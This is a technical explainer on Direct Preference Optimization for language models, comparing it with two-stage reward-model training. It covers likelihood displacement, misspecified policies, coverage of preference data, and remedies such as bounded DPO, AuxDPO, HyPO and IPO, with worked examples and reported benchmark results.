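A policy that shifts probability towards responses better than those in the data must take it from other responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, report an argument that we should expect the preferred responses to become less likely. If supervised training on the preferred responses makes the reference policy match their distribution exactly, the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is −KL(π_ref‖π). This is negative for every policy except the reference policy, so any improvement makes the preferred responses less likely on average. In their experiments, quality first improved and later declined as this average fell, and they concluded that decreasing likelihoods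 "are even necessary for improvement".

*The Importance of Online Data* objects to the premise, arguing that it's more natural to assume the reference policy produced both responses in each pair. But the preferred responses can become less likely in that case too. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, suppose the reference policy generates the pairs and judges compare only different responses. At the target policy, the average log-probability of the preferred responses is 0.21 lower than at the start. The average falls because A, the best response, gains only a little, while B, which is preferred in a fair share of comparisons, loses a lot. The policy that maximises J therefore meets the definition of likelihood displacement.

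A fall in the preferred response's probability is easier to defend when the probability moves to good responses missing from the data. *The Importance of Online Data* gives an example with three responses whose features lie on a line, but under the rewards printed there, the best response is already in the data. Different rewards show the intended effect. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy gives each response probability 1/3, and β = 1. Suppose also that the policy's logits must be proportional to position on the line, and that judges compare only the first two responses. DPO learns a reward gap of 1 between those two, and the shared parameter extends this gap to the third.

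| Response | True reward | In the data? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Yes | 33% | 9% |
| Second | 1 | Yes | 33% | 24% |
| Third | 2 | No | 33% | 67% |

The response that judges usually prefer becomes less likely, yet expected reward rises from 1.00 to 1.58 and the final policy matches the target exactly. *The Importance of Online Data* found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features. The preference pairs covered 50 responses but not the best one. Both DPO and a reinforcement learning method lowered the probability of preferred responses and raised that of the unseen best response. When the responses shared no features, DPO still raised the average probability of unseen responses, but nothing directed the increase toward the good ones.

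### What decides between the cases

As with "Never", "No" and "Yes", training on two of the three responses on a line moves the policy along that line towards the third, which isn't in the data. The third response is the best in one case and the worst in the other, so one policy improves and the other deteriorates.

More generally, suppose the preferred response loses probability a, the rejected response loses b, and all of it goes to responses with average reward r̄. Expected reward rises exactly when

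r̄ > (a r_w + b r_l)/(a + b).

A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore more likely to be harmful when that response is already among the best available, as a refusal is for an unsafe request, or when few responses are good. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that earlier studies found DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. When a request is open-ended and the responses in the data are mediocre, there are more good responses that could gain the lost probability.

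The log-probabilities that engineers usually record can't distinguish these cases, because they don't include the responses that gain probability. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs can't distinguish them either. *ECHO* (2026) traces some failures to a shift in the network's final hidden state that preferred and rejected responses share. The shift largely cancels in the gap between them, so the loss barely penalises it, and a model can still rank pairs well while its writing collapses. Across the paper's runs, ranking accuracy correlated at −0.78 with an external judge's assessment. Engineers have to sample from the model and score what it writes to find out where the probability went.

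### Remedies in the loss

The simplest remedy adds a supervised term, α times −log π_θ(y_w | x), to the DPO loss. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that this term easily outweighs the DPO term. The combined loss pushes up the preferred response's log-probability with weight βσ(−m) + α, where m is the margin, βσ(−m) comes from DPO and α comes from the supervised term. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised part is at least ten times the DPO part, and the DPO part shrinks as the margin grows. The combined loss also has a different minimiser from DPO in general, because the supervised term still pushes the policy away from π*, where the DPO pushes balance.

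DPO-Positive intervenes only when the preferred response falls below its starting probability. Writing r_θ for the implicit reward, its loss is

−log σ(r_θ(y_w) − r_θ(y_l) − λ max(0, −r_θ(y_w))).

In the example where the best response is outside the data, this penalty would discourage a change needed to reach the target policy, which is lowering the preferred response's probability from 33% to 24%.

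Bounded DPO, which Cho and colleagues propose, limits what training can gain by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces π_θ(y_l) in the loss with the mixture λπ_θ(y_l) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), where λ is between 0 and 1. The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), however rare the rejected response becomes. If the loss on a pair is no higher than at the start, the ratio of π_θ(y_w) to the mixture must be at least π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l). It follows that

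π_θ(y_w) ≥ (1 − λ)π_ref(y_w).

With λ = 0.5 and a dataset of one pair, the preferred response is proven to keep at least half its original probability. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Under ordinary DPO, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell. All three modified losses raised the log-probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one, but the added supervised term also moved the model far from the reference policy. The researchers then compared the methods on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

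| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO scored highest in every column, but it beat DPO by just one or two points or so on IFEval, which has only 541 prompts. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could account for much of the difference. The changes in likelihood were much larger than the changes in performance.

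The supervised term has had mixed results elsewhere. In the refusal experiment it prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering by CHES score raised them further. But in a comparison in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), adding it to DPO cut the length-corrected win rate from 9.4% to 4.3%. Limiting the push against rejected responses may also hurt generalisation, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised training on preferred responses alone.

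## What happens when the model cannot represent the target policy?

In the earlier example with skewed data, reward fell at first but recovered because a tabular policy can fit the rare comparisons without disturbing its fit to the common ones. A real network may be unable to fit both. Reward can then stay below its starting level even at the exact minimum of the DPO loss.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts, and a tabular policy needs a separate number for each. Gopalan (2025) points out in a talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, that an implicit reward can vary only as much as the model's several billion parameters allow.

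Each possible reward function for a prompt can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per response. Every setting of the network's parameters gives one implicit reward, and together these rewards form a surface with at most as many dimensions as there are parameters. The true reward lies on this surface, up to a constant for each prompt, exactly when the network can represent π*. The surface fills almost none of the space, so a reward function chosen at random would miss it. But human preferences aren't random, and we can't determine how far they lie from the surface by counting dimensions.

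### DPO as a projection

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) work out where DPO ends when the true reward is off the surface. Suppose judges compare responses i and j n_ij times and prefer i with probability p_ij, while the policy's implicit rewards predict a probability of q_ij. With unlimited data, the average loss on this pair is

−p_ij log q_ij − (1 − p_ij) log(1 − q_ij) = H(p_ij) + d(p_ij‖q_ij).

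H(p_ij) is the entropy of the judges' choices, which no policy can change. The other term, d(p_ij‖q_ij), is the KL divergence between the judges' choice probabilities and the predicted ones. Minimising the DPO loss therefore means minimising

the sum over pairs of n_ij d(p_ij‖q_ij).

DPO projects the true reward onto the surface by finding the implicit reward whose predictions are closest to the judges' choices. If the true reward is on the surface, every term can be zero, so the counts n_ij don't matter. Otherwise some error remains, and the counts determine which pairs DPO fits well.

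The two-stage method with an accurate reward model also gives the closest available policy to π*, but under a different measure of closeness. By the yardstick identity, maximising J over the policies the network can represent means minimising KL(π‖π*), which doesn't depend on the counts.

The two answers differ because the DPO derivation maximises J over all policies and only then restricts the policy to what the network can represent. More generally, *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues that constraints on training can obscure DPO's equivalence to the two-stage method, and it rederives DPO from a Gaussian estimation problem so that the analysis still holds under constraints. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) had already argued in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO methods handle constraints poorly and don't interpolate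 properly between the reference model and the preferences.

### An example with one adjustable parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with just three responses that shows how bad the projection can be. The middle, best and worst responses have rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, respectively.

At θ = 0, all three responses are equally likely and the expected reward is 1. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, and lowering θ does the opposite.

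Suppose judges almost always compare the middle response with the worst. The middle response usually wins, so DPO raises θ. This also makes the best response less likely, because the same parameter controls it. Expected reward is below 1 for every positive θ. With β = 2 and only these comparisons, the loss is lowest at θ = 0.5, where expected reward is about 0.88.

The table shows the result of exactly minimising the DPO loss for different mixes of comparisons, with β = 1. Gopalan and colleagues report the same θ, to two decimal places, for the two mixes that include all three pairs.

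| Comparisons or policy | θ | Chance of best response | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Middle–worst only | 1.00 | 9% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 50 middle–worst, 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 21% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Best–middle only | −0.50 | 51% | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Best–worst only | −2.00 | 87% | 1.75 | 1.09 |
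| Highest J this policy can reach | −1.00 | 66% | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Target policy π* (not representable) | – | 67% | 1.58 | 1.31 |

With the 50–5–5 mix, the best response ends up the least likely of the three. The cause cannot be the judges, who follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data, which are unlimited, or the minimisation, which is exact. It also cannot be poor coverage, because the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

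Reward also falls all the way to the minimum of the loss. As with a tabular policy, the loss is convex, so gradient descent with small steps moves θ steadily from 0 to 0.40, and the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.669. Expected reward falls as θ rises to about 1.005, so every step lowers it. In the tabular example with skewed data, training longer would have solved the problem, but here it makes the policy worse.

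With a smaller β of 0.1 and the 50–5–5 mix, DPO still fails, but reward ends only slightly below its starting level. It dips to 0.85 during training and finishes at 0.98. θ ends at about 4.0, where the policy writes the middle response 98% of the time. The same one-parameter policy could have reached a reward of almost 2 by nearly always writing the best response.

### How much depends on the mix of comparisons

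Suppose judges compare the best response with the middle one as often as with the worst one. DPO then ends below its starting reward whenever they compare the middle and worst responses more than about 3.6 times as often as either of the other pairs. This threshold is the same for every β. In the talk, Gopalan called this sensitivity to how often each pair is compared the more disturbing part of the result, because there is in general no way to predict whether the outcome will be good or bad.

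If the pairs in this example were sampled from the reference policy, all three comparisons would appear equally often and reward would rise to 1.17. More generally, DPO's projection becomes an ordinary least-squares fit, with the same solution as the two-stage method, when the pairs come from the reference policy, the reward gaps are small, and β is large. The example therefore applies mainly to off-policy datasets.

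### What the two-stage method does instead

For large β, the best policy stays close to the reference policy, and J has a simple approximation there. Let Δ be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of expected reward at the reference policy, and F the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy's distribution changes as the parameters move. Then

J ≈ starting reward + g·Δ − (β/2) Δ·FΔ,

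which is highest at Δ = F⁻¹g/β. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a natural gradient step. It is the ordinary gradient, rescaled so that distance refers to changes in the policy's probabilities and not to changes in its parameters.

In the three-response example, g = −1/3 and F = 2/3, so the step takes θ to −0.5/β, toward the best response. The worst response has little effect on this step, because a small change in θ moves probability between the other two responses and barely changes the worst response's probability. Comparisons with the worst response therefore carry almost no information about which way θ should move. DPO still uses them to set θ, because changing θ is its only way to fit them.

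Many different rewards lead to the same natural gradient step. Adding 1.5 to the rewards of both the middle and best responses, for example, makes no difference to it. Two rewards are equivalent in this sense if their difference δ satisfies

the sum over responses of π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0.

The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 are equivalent to −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which lie on the surface. DPO does not reach this point because adding 1.5 to the first two rewards changes how often those responses beat the third.

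### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues use this equivalence to fix DPO. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ(y) to each response's implicit reward during training. The loss on a pair becomes −log σ(m + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)), where m is the usual margin. The δ values must satisfy the equation above. They account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't act on, so that part no longer distorts θ. In the three-response example with β = 1, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.5 with both the 50–5–5 mix and the equal mix.

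The theorem behind AuxDPO needs a large β, so it doesn't cover small values such as the usual 0.1. At β = 1, J is highest at θ ≈ −1.0. AuxDPO moves θ only half as far as it should, but it still reaches a J of 1.12 out of a possible 1.15.

The method has a more serious problem with real datasets. With n preference pairs there are 2n extra numbers, and the constraint requires them to satisfy one equation per trainable parameter. Gopalan and colleagues note that n is typically much smaller than the number of parameters, so unless the gradients are linearly dependent, the only solution is to set every extra number to zero, which gives ordinary DPO. Their implementation for large models replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch and adds a term that keeps the extra numbers away from zero. These numbers will therefore usually violate the constraint, and any improvement may come from something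 other than the mechanism in the theorem.

The same arithmetic limits how far the three-response example applies to large models. A network with far more parameters than training pairs may be able to fit every pair it sees, and it has to compromise among them only when the data contain more independent comparisons than it can fit.

AuxDPO improved on DPO in experiments with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The most informative test checked the answers that Llama-3.1-8B generated to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Before preference training, the model got 25.4% right.

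| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

Most of the other results measure how often the model gives the preferred response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. After training on UltraFeedback, this accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 32% with AuxDPO and by 14% with DPO, relative to the starting model. For a small Qwen model it rose by 18% with AuxDPO and fell by 8% with DPO. As earlier sections explained, such rankings are weak evidence about what a model writes. None of the language-model experiments measures J or includes the two-stage method, so they don't show whether AuxDPO gets closer to that method's solution.

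Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of the network they trained. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained only the last block or a small adapter, as one would expect if limited capacity is the problem. But it also often outperformed DPO when they trained every parameter. AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the eight GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

### When the reward model is also too small

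The two-stage method avoids DPO's failure in the three-response example only if its reward model is accurate. Suppose the reward model can only represent rewards of the form u, −u and 0, the same surface DPO uses. With the 50–5–5 mix, it learns u = 0.40, and maximising J with this reward gives θ = 0.40, the same value DPO reaches. Expected learned reward rises from 0 to 0.10, while expected true reward falls from 1.00 to 0.90.

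Shi and colleagues work out which method achieves a higher J under the true reward in each situation, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent π*? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both reach π* |
| Yes | No | The two-stage method reaches the highest available J, and DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches π*, and the two-stage method may not |
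| No | No | Equal if both models can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

Their example of a policy that is too small has two good responses with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The policy has the same form as before, with probabilities proportional to e^θ and e^−θ for the good responses and 1 for the bad one. If judges compare all pairs equally often, comparing the bad response with one good response pushes θ up exactly as much as comparing it with the other pushes θ down. DPO therefore stays at θ = 0, where J is 0.67. With β = 0.1, J can reach about 0.89 if the policy almost always writes the same good response, no matter which.

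By the same symmetry, the gradient of J is zero at θ = 0, so exact gradient ascent from the reference policy would stay there too. The result in the table assumes the two-stage method finds the global maximum. In practice, noise in the sampled gradients would probably move the policy away from θ = 0, because that point is a local minimum of J when β is below 1/3. Gopalan and colleagues call this reward "degenerate and symmetric", and their own example doesn't depend on such a coincidence.

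The result reverses when the reward model is limited instead of the policy. Suppose the policy is tabular, but the reward model is constrained so that the bad response's reward is the average of the two good responses' rewards. The reward model then learns the same reward for all three, so the two-stage method leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO reaches π*.

When the reward model and the policy model are both too small, a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the reward model exaggerates the gap between good and bad responses, so the two-stage policy moves too far and DPO does better. The difference in J is only about 0.000005, however, so the example doesn't show that DPO can do much better.

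They also tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward and an online version of DPO that samples new pairs during training. Reinforcement learning did better than DPO when the true reward was available and half of the policy's blocks were frozen. DPO did better when the reward model was deliberately weak and the policy was fully trainable, and also when both the reward model and the policy were weak. The models were small and each result comes from three runs, but the results match the theory.

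### Is a reward easier to learn than its policy?

Which of these situations is typical depends on whether a good reward model is easier to obtain than a good policy. Shi and colleagues argue that it is, because of how language models write. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy has to choose each token, and to match π* it must weight each possible next token by exp(q/β), where

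q = β log(the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's ways of finishing the response).

This quantity depends on the reward and on every continuation the reference policy might generate, so it can be complicated even if the reward is simple. DPO has to learn it from the preference pairs, whereas the two-stage method learns r from the pairs and then works out the consequences by sampling.

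*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a maze. Recognising a successful route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every point.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) put numbers on this kind of difference in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They assume that the reward is a linear function of d_R features and that the policy's logits are linear in d_P features. With n comparisons and exact optimisation, the error from limited data is of order

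- √(d_R/n) for the two-stage method, and
- d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Both methods have another error that grows with β, because Nika and colleagues measure ordinary reward and the KL penalty keeps the policy from fully maximizing it. The two-stage method can reduce this error by lowering β, but in DPO a lower β increases the other error. The best compromise for DPO is a β of order √(d_P/n), which gives an error of the same order. With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and a million comparisons, the errors are about 0.01 for the two-stage method and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants.

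The same bounds can favour DPO. If the reward and the policy have the same number of features d and β is fixed at 0.1, DPO's data error is smaller once there are more than about 100d comparisons. DPO also has an advantage if the true reward isn't linear in the features but the target policy is still representable. The bound for the two-stage method then includes an error that more data can't remove, whereas lowering β as the data grow can shrink the corresponding term for DPO.

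Shi and colleagues show that a gap can exist even when both models have the same number of features. In their task, the model writes two tokens, and only k of the d features matter for the first token's reward. A reward-learning method that favours sparse solutions has an error of at most order √(k log d/n). DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because the first token's value also depends on what may follow, which involves all the features. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000 comparisons, these bounds are about 0.03 and 0.1. Beyond roughly a million comparisons, the bounds no longer show that reward learning has the smaller error. The advantage also depends on an estimator designed for sparse rewards, which engineers don't usually use to train reward models.

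Swamy and colleagues looked for the effect in real language models. They first proved, much as Shi and colleagues did, that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards. A reward model trained on the same pairs also can't add information about human preferences. Yet using a reward model helped when they trained Pythia models to write summaries. They sampled 25 summaries per prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary DPO, although both methods used the same human data, starting checkpoint and optimiser.

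Their explanation is that networks learn simple functions from less data, and that the reward for a good summary is simpler than the policy that writes one. Learning the reward first then narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Consistent with this, separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, and reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good as full-sized ones at picking the best of several summaries. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used to sample pairs barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra samples just make optimisation easier.

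They then tried to remove the advantage. When the summaries were only two words long, so that writing one was hardly more complex than judging it, the reward model improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. In another test, the reward was the overlap between a summary and a human-written one. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the human version, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The reward model gave no improvement in this test, although another pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly.

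The explanation predicts both outcomes, but the tests changed more than the relative complexity of reward and policy. Very short summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind, and a reward model may be bad at predicting overlap with a text it can't see. The explanation also predicts that the advantage disappears with enough data. In the ordinary summarisation task, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as Swamy and colleagues varied the share of the dataset they used. They take this to mean that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the policy directly.

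## What happens when the preference data are incomplete or finite?

DPO may not reach π* even with a tabular policy, which can represent π* exactly. Judges may never have compared some of the responses, and most pairs they did compare have only one label.

### Responses that nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three responses. The reference policy writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. The dataset holds one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. If a policy writes these two with probabilities a and b, the reference terms cancel and the DPO loss is

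log(1 + (b/a)^β).

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever the policy sometimes writes the first response (a > 0) and never writes the second (b = 0). A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, even though no judge ever saw the third response. The two-stage method can't produce this policy, because the reference policy never writes the third response, which makes the KL penalty infinite.

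The example comes from the proof of a theorem that every policy the two-stage method can reach by fitting a reward model and then maximising J exactly also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO has other minimisers too. So if PPO can exploit a mistake in the learned reward, DPO can arrive at the same bad policy, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model.

The second half depends on a response having zero probability under the reference policy, which Theorem 1 of the DPO paper excludes. If every response has nonzero reference probability and the reward model can represent the same rewards as the policy, the two methods have essentially the same solutions.

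Xu and colleagues also ran a small test without zero probabilities, using simple networks with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored uncompared responses too high, but PPO with a KL penalty still gave them low probability.

### Does the failure need extreme assumptions?

In the example, the judge always prefers the same response, which implies an infinite reward gap, and the implicit reward can be wrong by any amount. *The Importance of Online Data* shows that J can be minus infinity even without these two extremes. It assumes that true rewards are bounded and that the implicit reward's average squared error on the reference policy's own responses is at most a small number ε. The proof lowers the implicit rewards of the two covered responses by √ε, which leaves a little probability for the third.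 The reference policy never writes the third response, so giving it any probability makes the KL divergence infinite.

This proof still assumes a probability of zero, but a tiny positive probability causes almost the same problem. Suppose the three responses have rewards 1, 0 and 0, β = 1, and the third has probability 10⁻²⁰ under the reference policy. A long text can easily have a probability that low.

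| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Target policy | 73% | 27% | about 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| A bad policy | 37% | 13% | 50% | 0.37 | −22.0 |

The bad policy gives the first two responses the same probability ratio as the target does, so both policies have the same loss on that pair. If the pairs come from the reference policy, comparisons with the third response are so rare that the bad policy's average loss exceeds the minimum by less than 10⁻¹⁸. This difference is too small to detect with a dataset of realistic size.

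Training a tabular policy would not produce the bad policy, because no comparison changes the third response's logit. In a network, training on the other two responses could still change that logit, as happened to "Yes" in the earlier example of "No" and "Never".

### How much coverage does each method need?

When the preference pairs come from the reference policy, the largest value of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses measures their coverage of π. If this ratio is at most C, the average squared error of a reward function on π's responses is at most C times its average squared error on the reference policy's responses.

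*The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO's shortfall from J(π*) is at most of order C_all √ε, where C_all must bound the ratio for every policy, including the one that always writes the least likely response. C_all is therefore at least 10²⁰ in the example above. If C_all is infinite, the paper's counterexample rules out any guarantee.

For the two-stage method, the corresponding bound is C_near √ε, where C_near covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the policy that maximises the learned J has a divergence of at most 2R/β, so the bound can ignore policies further away. In the example with R = 1 and β = 1, even the largest possible error in the third response's reward multiplies its probability by at most e², or about 7. With β = 0.1 the factor is at most e²⁰, about 500 million, and the policy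 would still almost never write that response.

The guarantee depends on the limit on the reward model's outputs. The paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning would fail in the same way if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. It defends the assumption on the grounds that engineers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward. Even with the limit, the guarantee can be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted divergence is 20, which allows a policy to write a response half the time even if the reference policy gives that response a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. The paper conjectures that a KL penalty can't guarantee good results when the data cover only the best policy.

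### Checking the policy's own responses

The KL divergence in J is an average over responses from the current policy. Half the samples from the bad policy above would be the third response, each with a log-ratio of about 45, so the divergence is 22.4, and anyone sampling from the policy would notice the problem at once. The divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(π_ref‖π), is an average over the reference policy's responses. It is only 0.81 because the third response almost never appears among them. DPO similarly fails to detect the problem because it computes its loss only on the pairs in the dataset.

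*The Importance of Online Data* proposes Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) as a remedy. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored preference pairs and samples new responses from the current policy to estimate KL(π‖π_ref). It then updates the policy to reduce the DPO loss plus λ times this estimate. The new responses don't need to be labeled by judges or scored by a reward model.

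On a summarisation task, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4% with HyPO and 42.2% with DPO, and the divergence was 27 and 45 respectively. The gains for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were smaller. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, HyPO only matched the starting model's score, while DPO scored below it.

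HyPO's summaries still did worse than those PPO produced in an earlier study with a similar set-up, so missing KL control probably isn't DPO's only disadvantage. Like the supervised term that some methods add to DPO, HyPO's extra KL penalty moves the endpoint away from π*, in this case back towards the reference policy.

### One label per pair

Now suppose no response is missing. A prompt has two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. The reference policy writes each half the time, and β = 1. Bradley–Terry judges prefer A 73% of the time, and the target policy also writes A 73% of the time. But the dataset has only one label, which favours A.

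The margin m then grows without limit, as noted earlier. For a tabular policy and small steps it follows

m + eᵐ = 1 + 2t,

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The table uses a step size of 0.01.

| Steps | Margin | Chance of A | Loss | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 140 | 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.620 |
| 420 | 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.553 |
| 1,100 | 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.450 |
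| 7,600 | 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.340 |

Training reaches the target after about 140 steps and then overshoots it. After about 680 steps, J is back at its starting value, and from then on the policy is further from the target than the untrained model was. The overshoot is not visible in the loss, which keeps falling. Raw reward rises throughout because the label happens to favour the better response. In the other 27% of cases, the label favours B and every step lowers reward.

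Stopping at the right time would solve the problem for this pair, but the right time depends on the true reward gap, which can't be inferred from one label. If a tabular policy starts from even odds on many such pairs that share no responses, all their margins grow at the same rate. Stopping when the margins reach 1 goes too far on near-ties and not far enough where one response is much better. A network is partly protected because similar pairs with opposite labels produce opposing updates, but this protection weakens as the network memorises individual pairs.

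A few more labels may not help, because a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample, as *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out. Three independent judges with that preference agree unanimously 52% of the time. The paper also reports a simulation with three responses and one label for each pair, where all the labels were consistent with a single ranking. DPO ended up always producing the top response, whatever the value of β.

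Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove the general result for pairs that share no responses and have one label each. Driving the DPO loss to its lower limit requires only that the rejected responses lose all their probability and the preferred ones keep some. Almost all the probability can go to responses outside the data. They write that the coefficient β "cannot alter the final destination", though it affects how fast training approaches such a policy.

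### What β does when training stops early

In practice training stops at a finite margin, and β then affects the result in an unexpected way. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, assumes that a pair effectively stops training once the gradient of its loss with respect to the policy's log-ratio falls below a tolerance c. This tolerance stands for noise, a shrinking learning rate and limited training time. The log-ratio has then moved by

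(1/β) log(β/c − 1)

from the reference policy's value. If β is at most 2c, the gradient is too small from the start and the policy doesn't move. The movement is largest at β ≈ 4.6c and shrinks again for larger β.

Multiplying by β gives the final margin, log(β/c − 1). With β = 0.1 and c = 0.0006, roughly Kruzhilov's estimate for one set of runs, the margin is 5.1. The formula does not include the true reward gap, so a near-tie and a decisive preference end with the same margin.

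Those runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by plain gradient descent. Its KL divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but the model barely moved at the smallest β, 0.0005. Optimisers that adapt their step sizes, such as AdamW, partly hide this effect. Kruzhilov's rescaled loss separates β from the step size but has the same minimiser as DPO, so training on one-way labels still has no finite endpoint.

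### IPO gives each pair a finite endpoint

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the logistic loss with a squared one. Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), minimises the average of

(δ_π − δ_ref − 1/(2β))²,

where δ_π and δ_ref are the log-ratios that the two policies give to the pair. A single label now asks for a shift of exactly 1/(2β), and a policy that goes further gets pushed back. If a share p of many labels favours A, the best shift for two equally sampled responses is (2p − 1)/(2β).

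In the example above, IPO writes A 62% of the time when trained on one label and 56% of the time with unlimited labels. Both differ from the target's 73% because IPO maximises a different reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this reward is the chance that a response beats one drawn from the reference policy. It always lies between 0 and 1, so a certain win earns little more reward than a very likely one. When reward gaps are small, IPO's endpoint is close to the π* for a β four times as large, but no single adjustment of β makes the two agree when the gaps are large.

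IPO doesn't need Bradley–Terry preferences, and if the data cover every response, it has a single minimiser that stays close to the reference policy when β is large. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO for these reasons. When the data omit some responses, the minimiser is no longer unique, and *The Importance of Online Data* proves that IPO can then fail as badly as DPO.

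IPO also targets the same shift for every pair with a single label, however large or small the true reward gap. Fisch and colleagues instead train a reward model first and fit the policy's margin m to the model's reward gap, minimising (r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) − m)², so each pair has its own finite target. If the responses are varied enough, the minimiser is the policy that the two-stage method targets, so an accurate reward model leads to π*. The training data can include unlabelled pairs, because the reward model supplies the gaps.

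Errors in the reward model carry over to the policy, so Fisch and colleagues add a version that guards against the worst case among several plausible reward models. Their methods performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

### A stronger penalty for leaving the data

The general principle for incomplete data is pessimism. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates it with a choice among options whose rewards are estimated from past trials. Picking the option with the highest estimate favours options with few trials and lucky results. Picking the one with the highest lower confidence bound avoids this, and it requires good data only on the option whose reward we hope to match.

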